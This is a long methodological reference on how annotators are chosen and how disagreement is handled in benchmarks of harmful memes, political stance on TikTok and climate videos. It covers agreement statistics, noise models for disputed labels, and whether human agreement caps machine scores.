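Two papers on harmful memes give the clearest record of what training does. *Detecting Harmful Memes and Their Targets* (Pramanick, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2021) labelled 3,544 memes about COVID-19 as harmless, partially harmful or very harmful, and recorded whom the harmful ones targeted. Later that year, *MOMENTA* (Pramanick, Sharma and colleagues, 2021) added 3,552 memes about US politics. Both projects employed 15 linguists and specialists in language processing. *MOMENTA* calls them all experts, but they count as lay annotators here because neither profession trains people to judge harm.

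Before labelling the main datasets for MOMENTA, all 15 annotators labelled 200 memes, 100 on each topic. They then discussed their disagreements and labelled the same memes again. For the main datasets, each group of three annotators labelled a different share of the memes.

| Stage | Harmfulness, COVID-19 | Harmfulness, politics | Target, COVID-19 | Target, politics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First attempt | 0.241 | 0.271 | 0.317 | 0.325 |
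| Same memes after discussion | 0.704 | 0.711 | 0.815 | 0.826 |
| Main datasets | 0.683 | 0.675 | 0.782 | 0.790 |

The figures are average Cohen's kappas. If the annotators used each harmfulness label as often as it appears in the finished datasets, their raw agreement rose from about 60% to more than 80%.

Kappa fell by less than 0.04 when the annotators moved on to thousands of other memes (third row), so they had learned something they could apply to new cases. The second row alone is weak evidence of this, because people can remember what they decided in a discussion.

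They may have come to understand the memes better, or they may have agreed on a convention. The guidelines left plenty of room for conventions. The first paper defines a harmful meme as one with the potential to cause harm, but its guidelines count a meme as harmful only if someone intended the harm. A sincere post recommending a useless cure therefore fits the definition but not the guidelines. Annotators can settle such a question in minutes by discussing it. Newcomers also could not guess the labeling rule that memes promoting conspiracies target "society".

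The rise in agreement probably comes mostly from shared conventions. Professional linguists could presumably understand most of the memes from the start, and a few meetings can't have taught them much about how memes affect people. Conventions stated in the guidelines are fine because new annotators can learn them, but unwritten ones raise agreement within the group without helping anyone else reproduce the labels. To find out how much of the rise depends on unwritten conventions, researchers could train two groups separately with the same guidelines and compare labels between the groups.

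Research teams use different conventions for labelling harm. *From Recognition to Reasoning* (2025) combined five existing meme datasets and relabelled them under a single definition of harm, partly with models. This changed between 2.26% and 36.54% of the labels, depending on the dataset, mainly because the original teams had used different definitions and criteria. Five trained annotators checked 1,000 of the memes and reached a Fleiss' kappa of 0.81. Even if annotators within each original team had agreed this closely, the labels would still have been inconsistent between teams.

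Studies of medical texts offer some evidence on training lay annotators. Chapman, Dowling and Hripcsak (2008), in *Evaluation of training with an annotation schema for manual annotation*, had three physicians and three lay people mark clinical conditions in 23 emergency department reports before and after training. Even the physicians agreed more after learning a detailed scheme. *Mining FDA drug labels for medical conditions* cites the same study as finding that lay annotators need longer training but don't bias the labels. Its own two annotators, a nurse and an arts graduate with long experience of labelling medical documents, reached an F-measure of 0.85. However, marking disease names is less subjective than judging memes.

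### Crowdworkers compared with experts

Crowdworkers with hardly any training can match experts on an easy question. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *MULTIOPED*, collected one-sentence opinions on controversial questions, one from each side. Two annotators whom they call experts labeled each sentence as supporting or opposing the proposal in the question, and discussed their labels until they agreed. Three crowdworkers per sentence did the same task for a random sample of 500 sentences. Fleiss' kappa among the crowdworkers was 0.81, and Cohen's kappa between their majority vote and the experts' final label was 0.92.

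Since the two labels were about equally common, 0.92 means that the majority and the experts differed on roughly 20 sentences. This is very good agreement, but random errors alone would produce fewer differences. If each crowdworker independently mislabeled 5% of the sentences, the kappa among crowdworkers would be about 0.81, and their majority would be wrong on only about four of the 500. Most of the 20 differences are therefore more likely to come from sentences that the crowdworkers consistently read differently from the experts, or that the experts got wrong.

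These sentences are far simpler than memes. They average six words and have only two possible answers, and the experts had already excluded 30 questions that couldn't be answered with yes or no. Liu and colleagues also used only crowdworkers whom the platform rated as top performers. In *Re-examining Sexism and Misogyny Classification with Annotator Attitudes* (2024), 43 crowdworkers on the same platform, Amazon Mechanical Turk, relabelled texts for sexism and misogyny and reached an alpha of just 0.02. Their majority votes agreed with the datasets' original labels more than the individual crowdworkers agreed with each other.

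On video, trained annotators agreed with each other much more than crowdworkers did. *Knowing Your Annotator* (Barthet, Trivedi and colleagues, 2023) compared ten researchers and master's students from the University of Malta with the best ten of 25 crowdworkers. The annotators watched one-minute clips from shooter games and turned a mouse wheel to record how engaged the player seemed. Five people from each group rated each of two sets of 30 clips. Barthet and colleagues measured how closely each person's ratings rose and fell with the median of the rest of the group, on a scale from −1 to 1. The trained group averaged 0.30 and the crowdworkers −0.26.

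Before rating the games, both groups also tracked the brightness of a green screen and the pitch of a tone, which takes no knowledge of emotion. The trained group scored 0.09 for brightness and 0.20 for pitch, compared with −0.30 and −0.34 for the crowdworkers. The gap on the pitch test was almost as large as the gap on engagement. The trained annotators all worked in the same room on the same machine, with researchers from the study present to answer questions, while the crowdworkers used their own equipment in places of their choice. The study is therefore good evidence that supervised annotators in a laboratory are more reliable, but weak evidence that training in emotion research made them so.

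Instructions can distort such comparisons too. Experts and crowdworkers judged the suicide risk of 242 Reddit users from their posts. *How Technology Impacts and Compares to Humans in Socially Consequential Arenas* (2022) reports an alpha of 0.55 for the crowdworkers and describes the experts' judgements as higher in quality. But *An ensemble deep learning technique for detecting suicidal ideation from posts* (2021) points out that the experts had long instructions and the crowdworkers short ones. *Leveraging Reddit for Suicidal Ideation Detection*, a review of such datasets, reports that more detailed instructions increased agreement on this material. A fair test would give both groups the long instructions.

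Experts and lay people can also differ in what they consider harmful, even when both work carefully. In *Insights on Disagreement Patterns in Multimodal Safety Perception across Diverse Rater Groups* (2024), safety experts and a demographically diverse group of raters judged the same AI-generated images. Of the images that the diverse raters considered unsafe, a majority of the experts considered 25% safe. Disagreement was high for images that reflect social biases, which the diverse raters flagged and the experts did not. But the experts flagged some violent images that the diverse raters did not, and in an earlier text dataset the expert labels were stricter than the crowd's. Because neither group is consistently stricter, adding or subtracting a fixed amount would not turn one group's ratings into the other's.

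No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to make an equally direct comparison for memes or frames. FigSIM comes closest, but it has one annotator per profession and does not report their results separately.

### Why two experts from one team can agree too well

The main argument for using experts is that they know the theory behind the categories and so apply it more consistently, but a professional title doesn't guarantee consistency. *Clinical sentiment analysis of ICU notes* reports a Fleiss' kappa of only 0.19 among clinicians who judged the sentiment of 300 intensive-care notes. For *BiaSWE* (2025), two to four experts labelled each of 450 Swedish posts. At least one expert labelled 288 of the posts as hate speech, but all of a post's experts agreed on that label for only 172. Knowledge of the subject seems to help only if the experts also agree on how to turn it into labels.

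Two experts from one laboratory usually agree on that, because they have often read the same papers and written the guidelines together. This can make the labels look more reproducible than they are. Suppose, as an invented example, that the guidelines leave a fifth of the items open, and experts in the field decide these by one of two equally popular rules. Two colleagues who follow the same rule agree on all these items. If they agree on 90% of the others, their raw agreement is 92%, and with two equally common labels their kappa is 0.84. An outside expert who is equally likely to follow either rule would agree with them on 82% of items on average, for a kappa of 0.64. Any rule that only one team uses will have this effect.

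Agreement also depends on the individual annotators. In *D-HUMOR* (2025), trained annotators under expert supervision labelled memes for dark humour with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.70, but Cohen's kappa for individual pairs ranged from 0.59 to 0.86. With only two of these annotators, the project could have reported either figure, and readers would have drawn quite different conclusions about the same task.

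For this reason, the kappa of 0.65 between FigSIM's psychologist and computing researcher may be better evidence of reproducible labels than the kappa of 0.77 between two physicians. The FigSIM annotators came from different professions, although they shared some conventions from attending the same pilot meetings.

Lay annotators are less likely than experts to share the assumptions of one school of thought, as long as researchers recruit them independently. They are also cheap enough to recruit in large numbers. Liu and colleagues paid $1.25 for ten stance questions, and the suicide-risk judgements cost nine cents per Reddit user. With several labels per item, researchers can see where annotators disagree, while labels from two experts show this only roughly.

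The third argument for lay annotators is that they show how the audience reads an item, but this depends on who they are and what they are asked. A random crowdworker is as much an outsider to r/SuicideMeme as a psychologist is. *Whose View of Safety?* (2025) asked raters separately how harmful an image was to them and how harmful other people would find it. If annotators get only one question about harm, some will report their own reaction and others will guess other people's.

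Keeping many viewpoints lowers agreement between annotators. *Human-Centered Multimodal Fusion for Sexism Detection in Memes* (2026) uses a dataset of 3,984 memes, each labelled by six annotators. Fleiss' kappa was 0.28 for whether a meme is sexist, about 0.19 for whether it promotes or criticises sexism, and 0.10 for one of the detailed categories. Trained annotators also agree less on finer distinctions. In D-HUMOR, kappa fell from 0.70 for the presence of dark humour to 0.59 for its intensity, so training reduces this problem but does not remove it.

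### Authors who label their own datasets

Authors often label the data themselves, as with the stance labels in ClimateMemes and the frames of the 600 news photographs. They know the guidelines better than anyone they could hire, and they have a strong interest in getting difficult cases right. Researchers who need rare combinations of skills may have little choice. For *Constructing a semantic predication gold standard from the biomedical literature*, a linguist, a computer scientist and a physician labelled their own corpus because outside annotators would have needed to know almost all of biomedicine.

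Authors who label their own data know the hypothesis, which can bias their labels even when they don't intend to cheat. If two authors share the same expectation, their agreement rises along with the bias. Adding a second author as an annotator therefore protects against individual mistakes but offers hardly any protection against this bias.

Outsiders can provide a better check with little extra work. *MemeTrace* (2026), which tests systems that trace where memes come from, had two volunteers who were not co-authors rescore the systems' reports on 20 memes, with the systems' names removed and the reports shuffled. The volunteers still preferred the authors' system to a rival with web search on 18 of the 20 memes. Their agreement, measured as an intraclass correlation, was 0.80 for the average of their two scores, which corresponds to about 0.67 for one volunteer alone.

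The same approach would work for labels. Authors could write the guidelines and train the annotators, but have a random sample labelled by people who don't know the study's hypothesis. If the study tests a model's output, no annotator should see that output before labelling. None of this requires experts, and an outside expert who knows the team's earlier papers may guess the hypothesis.

### Which labels suit which annotators

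Lay annotators are a good choice for labels that depend on a plain reading, such as the stance of a short, explicit statement. FigSIM's kappa of 0.88 for modality suggests that people from different fields can also agree on how a meme combines text and image. *BioCause* reports that linguists reliably mark negation and speculation in biomedical texts but may be overwhelmed by working out which biological event causes another, a task that needs domain experts.

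*Constructing a semantic predication gold standard from the biomedical literature* notes that experts tend to infer things from background knowledge. This helps when the label concerns what is true or likely, but hurts when it concerns what the text states. For example, a psychologist who sees signs of depression in a meme may be right about its author but still label the meme incorrectly if the guidelines cover only its visible content.

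Experts are the better annotators for labels taken from a theory or a clinical scale and for frames with technical definitions, and they should preferably come from at least two teams. Lay annotators can learn many of these frames, however, as the undergraduates who labelled the Media Frames Corpus did after months of training. The people who encounter the material are the better annotators for perceived harm, offence or humour, and researchers should recruit them from the groups concerned. Experts can still judge whether an item breaks a written policy, but this is a separate label and should have a different name.

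Neither expert nor lay annotators are clearly better placed to understand coded references. A psychologist may recognise an allusion to a treatment, and a regular user of the forum may know that a certain template always means a joke. The relevant expertise is familiarity with the community, which professional qualifications don't measure. Researchers can test for it by asking candidates to explain a few memes in their own words before hiring annotators.

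## Meme and video benchmarks that drop or relabel disputed items

Even with three annotators per item, researchers have to decide what to do when the three disagree. Most take a vote. Two benchmarks from 2026 go further: IRON-Meme drops memes on which no two annotators agree, and TikStance sends disputed items back for relabelling before it takes a vote. Both policies make the finished labels more uniform, and both affect how its agreement figures and scores should be read. (Calculations in this section without a named source are this reference's own.)

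### How IRON-Meme lost a fifth of its memes

*IRON-Meme* (Bollici, de Giorgis and colleagues, 2026) tests whether vision-language models can tell how political memes portray social groups. Three students of social and political science independently labeled 1,410 memes over three months. For each meme, they chose the social identities it judges, such as "men" or "climate activist", from a list of about 40. They marked each identity as "ingroup" if the meme supports it or "outgroup" if the meme targets it, and gave it one or more of nine narrative roles, such as hero, villain, victim, sage or fool. A complete label is a triple, such as "climate activist, outgroup, fool".

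A triple became a gold label if at least two students had chosen it. All three agreed on 30.85% of the memes (435), and two agreed on another 48.01% (677). The researchers dropped the remaining 298 memes because no two students had chosen the same triple. They also excluded two others, which left 1,110.

| Label | Jaccard index | Fleiss' kappa | Perfect agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Viewpoint (ingroup or outgroup) | 0.794 | 0.594 | 60.07% |
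| Social identity | 0.660 | 0.694 | 45.82% |
| Narrative role | 0.532 | 0.509 | 26.31% |
| Whole triple | 0.403 | 0.426 | 30.85% |

Viewpoint has the highest Jaccard index but not the highest kappa, because it has only two values and one of them, "outgroup", is much more common. Narrative roles were the hardest to agree on, which Bollici and colleagues attribute to subjective interpretation and implicit assumptions about groups.

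The agreement figures appear to cover all 1,410 memes, rather than only the 1,110 that were retained. Each of the four percentages in the last column corresponds to a whole number of memes out of 1,410, but three of them are impossible with 1,110. Reporting agreement for the full set is more informative, because removing the worst disputes would raise the figures.

The table shows perfect agreement more often for triples than for roles, which is puzzling because students who chose identical triples must also have chosen identical roles. Perhaps a meme counted as perfect for triples if all three students had at least one triple in common, even if one of them had added another.

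The paper's example of a dropped meme suggests that the rule is too strict. The meme is about the ocean being "so hot right now". One student labelled it "climate activist, ingroup, sage", another "climate activist, ingroup, winner", and the third "climate denier, outgroup, fool". No two triples match, but the first two students agreed on the identity and viewpoint. The third may have described the same joke from the other side, so all three may have understood the meme in the same way. Since the benchmark scores identities, viewpoints and roles as separate tasks, the researchers could have kept this meme for identity and viewpoint and left it out only for roles.

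The rule also removes labels from memes that stay in the benchmark. In another example, all three students labeled Democrats as the outgroup, and one also labeled Republicans as ingroup sages. The gold label leaves out the Republicans, so a system that includes them loses precision even though a trained annotator gave the same label.

The retained memes are still not easy for newcomers. Five untrained people labelled 214 of them and reached an average macro F1 of 49.38, compared with 58.67 for Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash. When every label counts equally, their precision was almost identical to the model's (58.60 against 58.68), but their recall was much lower (63.97 against 79.14), so they lost points mostly by leaving labels out. Bollici and colleagues suggest that people have individual biases and that the model recognises more of the references. The gold labels may also reflect conventions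 that the students learned from their codebook over three months and that an untrained person would have to guess.

### When TikStance measured agreement

*TikStance* (Zhang, Niu and Zhang, 2026) consists of 161 TikTok videos about Donald Trump, Joe Biden or Kamala Harris and 13,876 comments on them. Each video and comment is labelled "favor", "against" or "none" for its stance towards the politician. Twelve trained annotators worked in fixed groups of three and labelled each item independently. If a group disagreed, the item went back for relabelling, and a majority vote settled any remaining dispute.

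Krippendorff's alpha was 0.743 for Trump, 0.723 for Biden and 0.722 for Harris. The paper states that these values were computed after the relabelling, and it gives none from before it.

The order matters because alpha is supposed to estimate how well independent annotators reproduce each other's labels. Relabelling only the disputed items biases alpha upward, because items on which annotators agreed by luck keep their labels while the others get another chance to match. If annotators had chosen at random among three equally common stances on every difficult item in both rounds, relabelling would still have raised alpha from about 0.71 to 0.74.

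The effect can be much larger if annotators know that an item is disputed or have discussed it. The TikStance annotators did not discuss items during the initial labelling, but the paper does not report whether they discussed them later or saw each other's labels.

An experiment with short texts suggests how much reviewing labels can change measured agreement. For *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) had four annotators decide whether one statement follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and explain each label. At least a month later, the annotators judged all the labels and explanations for each item, including their own, without being told who had written them. Alpha was 0.35 for the original labels, 0.50 after the researchers removed labels rejected by the annotators who had assigned them, and 0.69 when they instead kept only labels that at least two of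 the other three annotators accepted. All three values come from the same four people and the same 500 items, so a reader who saw only the 0.69 would not know how much the annotators had originally disagreed.

Relabelling can still improve the data by catching careless mistakes. The alpha calculated after relabelling is also useful because it indicates how much disagreement was left for the vote to settle. If annotators used the three stances in about the same proportions as in the gold labels, and all remaining disputes were two to one, then annotators still disagreed on 24% to 28% of the items after relabelling. The vote removes few bad items, because three people choosing among three stances at random would produce a majority 78% of the time.

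The missing figure is the agreement before relabelling, which was almost certainly lower. Klie and colleagues recommend evaluating each batch of labels before correcting or adjudicating it, which would provide this figure. *UrduMMLU* (2026), a benchmark of Urdu exam questions, follows this order. Two annotators agreed on 14,459 of 16,070 eligible questions (90.0%), and the researchers reported this figure before dropping the other 1,611. If they had measured agreement after dropping those questions, it would have been 100% regardless of the quality of the labels.

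### Easy items, hard items and lucky agreement

Dropping disputed items does not remove every doubtful label, because annotators can also agree by chance. *From Annotator Agreement to Noise Models* (Beigman Klebanov and Beigman, 2009) proposes a way to estimate how many doubtful labels remain.

Their model assumes that every item is either easy or hard. All annotators give an easy item the same label. On a hard item, each annotator independently flips a coin, which may be biased differently for each annotator. Any disputed item must therefore be hard, but annotators can also agree on a hard item by chance.

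For two possible labels, the probability that all $k$ annotators agree on a hard item is

$$p = \prod_{j=1}^{k} q_j + \prod_{j=1}^{k} (1 - q_j)$$

where $q_j$ is the probability that annotator $j$ chooses the first label. With fair coins, $p$ is 1/2 for two annotators, 1/4 for three and 1/16 for five.

If two annotators agree on easy items and guess at random between two labels on hard ones, they will agree on about half of the hard items by chance. So if they disagree on 100 of 1,000 items, about 100 more hard items are among the 900 they agreed on, and about 11% of the agreed items are noise.

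The coins could have matched more often than expected, so Beigman Klebanov and Beigman also calculate an upper limit. Let $X$ be the unknown number of hard items among $n$ items, with $d$ disputes observed. If every value of $X$ was equally likely beforehand, then

$$P(X > t \mid d) = \frac{\sum_{i=t+1}^{n} \binom{i}{d}\, p^{\,i-d}}{\sum_{i=d}^{n} \binom{i}{d}\, p^{\,i-d}}$$

They take the smallest $t$ for which this probability is below 5% and call it $t_0$. The noise among the agreed items is then at most

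$$\gamma = \frac{t_0 - d}{n - d}$$

with 95% confidence. In the example, about 125 hard items could be hidden among the 900, which gives a limit of 13.8%. Kappa is 0.8 if the two labels are equally common, a value that most researchers would accept without further checks. To bring the limit down to 5%, the two annotators could disagree on only 33 of the 1,000 items, for a kappa of 0.93.

| Annotators | Items on which all agree, of 1,000 | Likely noise among them | Upper limit (95%) |
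|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 900 | 11% | 13.8% |
| 3 | 850 | 6% | 7.7% |
| 5 | 660 | 3.5% | 5% |

The rows for two and three annotators cover the same set of 800 easy and 200 hard items. A third annotator exposes about half of the hard items that stay hidden with two. The row for five annotators covers a harder set, with a kappa between 0.52 and 0.73 depending on how the annotators split on the 340 disputed items. Its agreed items are cleaner than those in the set with a kappa of 0.8, because five annotators who guess rarely all choose the same label. Many researchers would still reject such a dataset for its low kappa.

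Noise also makes systems harder to compare. Suppose two systems are equally good on easy items and guess on the 125 hidden hard ones. On each hard item, each system has a 1/4 chance of being the only one to match the gold label. The difference in their number of correct answers then has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{125/2} \approx 7.9$. Beigman Klebanov and Beigman use Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for any distribution, to set a 95% limit of 4.5 standard deviations. By this standard, a lead of up to 35 items, or 3.9% of the 900, could be due to chance.

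The figure of 35 is cautious. The normal distribution approximates 125 coin flips well, so according to the paper, a limit of two standard deviations could be used instead. That limit would be about 16 items, or 1.8%, which is still larger than the gap between many neighbouring systems on a leaderboard.

Under this model, only the 435 unanimous memes in IRON-Meme would qualify as gold. The 677 kept on a two-to-one vote would count as hard, because annotators in the model never disagree on an easy item. This is too strict for memes with several labels each, where one student may have overlooked a character. Beigman Klebanov and Beigman acknowledge that with many annotators the model would have to allow for such slips.

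### Testing on agreed items only

Beigman Klebanov and Beigman want researchers to test systems only on items that all annotators agree on, and to report an estimate of the remaining noise. They argue that no one can determine the correct label for a hard item under the current guidelines, so a benchmark has no fair way to choose between two systems that label it differently. They would use the hard items to improve the theory behind the labels, and add them to the test once the theory can settle them. SemEval-2016 had a milder version of this policy, which required 60% of annotators to agree on a tweet.

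The main objection is that the test becomes easier than the material a system will face in use. Leonardelli, Menini and colleagues (2021), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, measured this for OffensEval 2020, a competition to detect offensive tweets. They had five crowdworkers relabel 1,173 of its test tweets and grouped the tweets by how many of the five agreed. They calculated how well 81 of the competing systems did on each group.

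| Agreement among five crowdworkers | Tweets | Systems' average F1 |
|---|---|---|
| All five | 887 | 0.915 |
| Four to one | 173 | 0.817 |
| Three to two | 113 | 0.656 |

Weighting the three F1 values by the number of tweets gives a rough estimate of the overall score, about 0.88. Testing only on the unanimous tweets would have raised it by about four points. *When Annotators Disagree, Topology Explains* (2025) found a similar decline with several other models on a related dataset.

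Leonardelli and colleagues conclude that benchmarks should contain more disputed items, but their data also support leaving them out. The majority of a new panel of five people differed from the official label on 75 tweets, and about half of these were among the 113 that split three to two. The new panel therefore matched the official label on only about two thirds of the split tweets. The systems' F1 of 0.656 is no worse, although F1 is not quite the same measure as the share of matching labels. Much of the drop in scores on disputed tweets may come from labels that another panel would not have reproduced.

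Dropping disputed items also removes interpretations that only some people have. Suppose a meme contains an insult that only members of the targeted group recognise. If one of three annotators belongs to that group, the annotators will disagree and the meme will be dropped. A system that never recognises such insults will get the same score as one that does. Under a majority rule, the meme stays in the test, but with a label the group would consider wrong.

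Requiring unanimity can also discard easy items. If each of five annotators mislabels 5% of the easy items by mistake, about 23% of those items will get at least one wrong label. Most of these will be dropped, although nobody would dispute them after a second look.

### Where the coin flip fails

The model's noise estimate depends on the assumption that labels on hard items are random. Leonardelli and colleagues tested this by training a classifier on 900 tweets that had split the crowdworkers three to two. The classifier reached an F1 of 0.639 on new tweets when trained with the majority labels, but 0.505 when trained with random ones. If the crowdworkers had labeled these tweets at random, the majority labels would have been no more useful than the random ones. Some of the tweets may have been easy ones that two people mislabeled, but the model doesn't allow for that either.

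Leonardelli and colleagues read the tweets on which annotators disagreed and found many rhetorical questions, general outbursts of anger and remarks that needed more context. They attributed most of the disagreement to real differences in interpretation.

The original evidence that annotators label hard items at random came from the researchers' own work on metaphor, where annotators retracted some of their labels after four to eight weeks. But if labels on hard items were pure chance, people with similar preferences would agree with their own earlier labels no more often than with each other's. The crowdworkers who relabelled disputed texts for Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues were somewhat more consistent with themselves than with each other, so part of the disagreement comes from stable differences between people. *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech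 Detection* (2021) recommends checking self-consistency because even a person with an unusual opinion should be able to repeat it.

Annotators also differ in which labels they prefer. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) analysed the four VariErr annotators and found that one used "neutral" most often and another "contradiction". The coin-flip model allows for this by letting each annotator have a different bias, but it doesn't account for annotators whose choices on hard items depend on each other, for instance because they learned the same unwritten rule.

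The assumption makes an enormous difference to the estimate. Take again two annotators who agree on 900 of 1,000 items:

- If they share so many habits that they agree on 80% of the hard items, the 100 disputes imply 500 hard items. Of these, 400 are hidden among the agreed ones, which is 44% of the gold set.
- If their labels on hard items are independent coin flips, about 11% of the gold set is hard.
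- If there are no hard items and each annotator makes random slips on about 5% of the items, both will slip on the same item only about three times, and 0.3% of the gold set is wrong.

Kappa is 0.8 in all three cases if the labels are equally common. The 13.8% is therefore an upper limit only if the coin-flip assumption holds. Two annotators from one team could easily leave more doubtful items than that in the gold set. A third annotator from outside the team would help distinguish these cases.

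### The argument for keeping the variation

Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, argues against filtering out disputed items or reducing them to one label. Plank prefers the word "variation" to "disagreement" because "disagreement" implies that two readings cannot both hold. If several readings are plausible, the spread of labels is information about the item, which voting or filtering discards. A system trained and tested on single labels also can't get credit for recognising that an item is ambiguous.

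Plank wants researchers to publish each annotator's labels, even if only for a small part of the dataset, along with details about the annotators and the labelling process. Plank also recommends testing systems on more than their accuracy against a single label, for example by scoring them against the distribution of human answers or separately by level of annotator agreement.

This argument depends on how much of the disagreement is real variation rather than error. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) cites an analysis of two datasets in which people chose the better of several AI answers. They disagreed on over 30% of the examples, and fewer than a quarter of those disagreements came purely from error. Plank accepts that errors exist and calls separating them from real variation an open challenge.

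In the VariErr experiment, labeling errors and valid disagreement often occurred in the same item. Its 500 texts had 878 distinct labels, and annotators later withdrew their support for 129 of those labels (15%). At least one label was an error in 188 of the texts. After the researchers removed these errors, the 500 texts still had an average of 1.5 valid labels each. The texts came from a collection chosen for earlier disagreement, so the share of items with several valid labels would be lower in a random sample. Dropping every disputed item from such material would discard many valid readings, while keeping every label would preserve the errors.

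The method takes a lot of time. Each annotator spent about 26 hours on labels and explanations and another 15 judging them. Researchers could save time by using it only on disputed items. At the same pace, the three students could have explained and rechecked their labels for IRON-Meme's 298 dropped memes in about 24 hours each.

The coin-flip model treats all disagreement on a hard item as error. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) offers a more general model, in which annotators can also disagree because they read the item differently. Annotator $i$'s reading of item $j$ is $\mu_{ij} = \mu_j + \delta_{ij}$, where $\mu_j$ is the reading that annotators share and $\delta_{ij}$ is this annotator's departure from it. The recorded label can also differ from the annotator's own reading because of measurement error.

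EXIST, a recurring competition to detect sexism in memes and other posts, already follows a policy close to Plank's by inviting entrants to train systems on its annotators' disagreement. *AI Wizards at EXIST 2026* (2026) describes an entry trained on "soft" labels, which record this disagreement, instead of a single answer per meme. Researchers who want a single answer can still use the organisers' majority labels, as *Human-Centered Multimodal Fusion for Sexism Detection in Memes* did. If a dataset contains only majority labels, researchers can't recover the disagreement from it.

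Keeping all the labels does not ensure that systems will learn minority views. *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (2026) tested models designed to predict individual annotators' answers. The more an annotator disagreed with the others, the worse the predictions were, and having fewer labels from that person did not explain the difference. The models therefore did worst on the people whose views a majority vote erases. Researchers could find this only because the datasets had kept each annotator's labels.

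The two sides partly answer different questions. Items that annotators agree on are the better test of whether a system applies settled categories correctly, and of which of two systems does so more reliably. They can't show whether a system detects that an item has several readings, or whose reading its output matches when people differ. A benchmark can serve both purposes by reporting scores on agreed and disputed items separately. For IRON-Meme, that would mean publishing the 298 dropped memes with all three students' labels. TikStance has no public release yet, so its researchers could still include the labels from before the relabelling and the alpha for those labels.

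## Climate change videos and the use of human agreement as an upper limit

Researchers often treat agreement between annotators as a target for systems as well as a check on the labels. Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2024), in *MultiClimate*, list their two annotators' agreement in the same table as the models' scores, in a row called "HUMAN". The row shows 0.826 and the best model reached 0.747, so it is tempting to conclude that the model was eight points short of the best possible result. But a system can score higher than the rate at which two annotators agree. (Calculations in this section without a named source are this reference's own.)

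### Stills, sentences and two annotators

The researchers searched YouTube for "climate change" and downloaded 100 English videos with Creative Commons licences. They took a still from every five-second segment and matched it by hand to the sentence being spoken, which gave 4,209 pairs. Two of the paper's authors labelled the pairs "support" (1,847), "neutral" (1,192) or "oppose" (1,170). They deliberately ignored the surrounding sentences when judging each pair. If the still and the sentence conflicted, they followed whichever evoked stronger emotions related to the stance.

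Long sentences run across several stills, so about half the still-sentence pairs share their sentence with another pair, but their labels can differ. For example, a sentence explaining that the word "wild" refers to something uncontrollable is labelled "neutral" with the first still and "oppose" with the next, five seconds later. A model that uses only the text has the same input for both pairs, so it has to get one of them wrong.

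The dataset has 80 videos for training, ten for development and ten for testing. Both annotators labelled the ten test videos, so only 420 pairs have two labels. Cohen's kappa was 0.703. Agreement ranged from 0.644 on a video for South African company directors to 0.936 on one about trade and investment in Asia.

The 0.826 appears to be the average of the ten videos' agreement rates, which gives a short video as much weight as a long one. Across all 420 pairs, the two annotators agreed on about 81.3% and disagreed on about 79 pairs. The models' scores are also shares of all 420 pairs, so 0.813 is the fairer comparison. Wang and colleagues do not say whose label became the gold label when the annotators disagreed. The calculations below assume each gold label came from one annotator, as in the rest of the dataset.

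### The models from 2024 and a later score

| Model | Input | Accuracy | Weighted F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDEFICS, not trained on the dataset | Still and sentence | 0.347 | 0.270 |
| BLIP | Still and sentence | 0.462 | 0.292 |
| Llama 3, not trained on the dataset | Sentence | 0.485 | 0.451 |
| IDEFICS, trained on the dataset | Still and sentence | 0.600 | 0.591 |
| BERT | Sentence | 0.705 | 0.705 |
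| BERT and ViT combined | Still and sentence | 0.747 | 0.749 |
| "HUMAN" | Still and sentence | 0.826 | 0.823 |

These models date from 2018 to 2024, and none has more than nine billion parameters. BLIP's two figures are exactly what a system would get by always answering "support".

The latest published score appears to be 0.762, from September 2025. Pangtey, Kabde and colleagues (2025) reached it in *Two Stage Context Learning with Large Language Models for Multimodal Stance Detection*, where they added machine-written summaries and image captions. That is about six more correct pairs than the best result from 2024. When they reran the combination of BERT and ViT, they got 0.731, about seven fewer correct pairs than the 0.747 another team had reported for the same two models. Scores for the vision-language models of 2026 are hard to find, so the table doesn't show what current systems can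 do.

### A claim without a source

Boguslav and Cohen (2017), in *Inter-Annotator Agreement and the Upper Limit on Machine Performance*, could not find a source establishing that human agreement limits machine performance, and neither could a professional literature search service. The idea sounds reasonable, because if people can't agree on an answer, it is hard to see how a machine could do better. Boguslav and Cohen quote six papers that make the claim, including one that calls average agreement an upper bound "on the accuracy of any classifier". Another makes the more modest claim that agreement limits "our ability to measure automated performance".

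The search found counterexamples in six papers, which reported a total of 20 systems that scored above the agreement between annotators. The systems' median score was 0.836, and the median agreement was 0.75.

Boguslav and Cohen looked specifically for such systems, so the 20 they found don't show how common such systems are. Many of the comparisons are also uneven, since researchers usually measure agreement with kappa and systems with F1, which doesn't correct for chance. Boguslav and Cohen defend the comparison for tasks such as finding names in a text, where chance agreement is close to zero, but that defence doesn't apply to tasks with a few fixed labels.

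Some cases of systems exceeding human agreement are still convincing. In a study of deception in real trials, people could barely tell lies from truth and their kappa was between 0.01 and 0.20, but a system based on decision trees did significantly better. Whether a speaker lied doesn't depend on what the annotators think, so their confusion doesn't limit how well the system can do. In a 2015 competition on clinical notes, a few systems matched the adjudicated labels better than the annotators themselves had.

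In *NepPlural* (2026), for example, annotators and models labelled the personas expressed in comments about migration from Nepal. A native speaker scored 0.75 against the other annotators' labels. Models that could answer "no persona" scored between 0.75 and 0.86.

Low agreement can still be a sign that systems will score lower. Across all the systems that Boguslav and Cohen examined, including those below the supposed ceiling, scores tended to be higher where agreement was higher, with a rank correlation of 0.51. However, *Automatic Extraction of Structured Information from Brain MRI Reports* (2026) compared 17 categorical variables and found that the model did no worse on those with low human agreement.

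### Simulated annotators

Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, used simulations to work out when a model's performance exceeds the agreement between annotators. Each simulated item had one number, and a higher number made an annotator more likely to label the item "positive". Two simulated annotators followed this rule independently. Each labelled half of the 1,000 training items, and both labelled the same 100 test items. A simple statistical model learned from the combined training labels.

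Over 100 runs, the model's average F1 against the annotators was 0.67, but the annotators' F1 against each other was only 0.58. The corresponding kappas were about 0.35 and 0.16.

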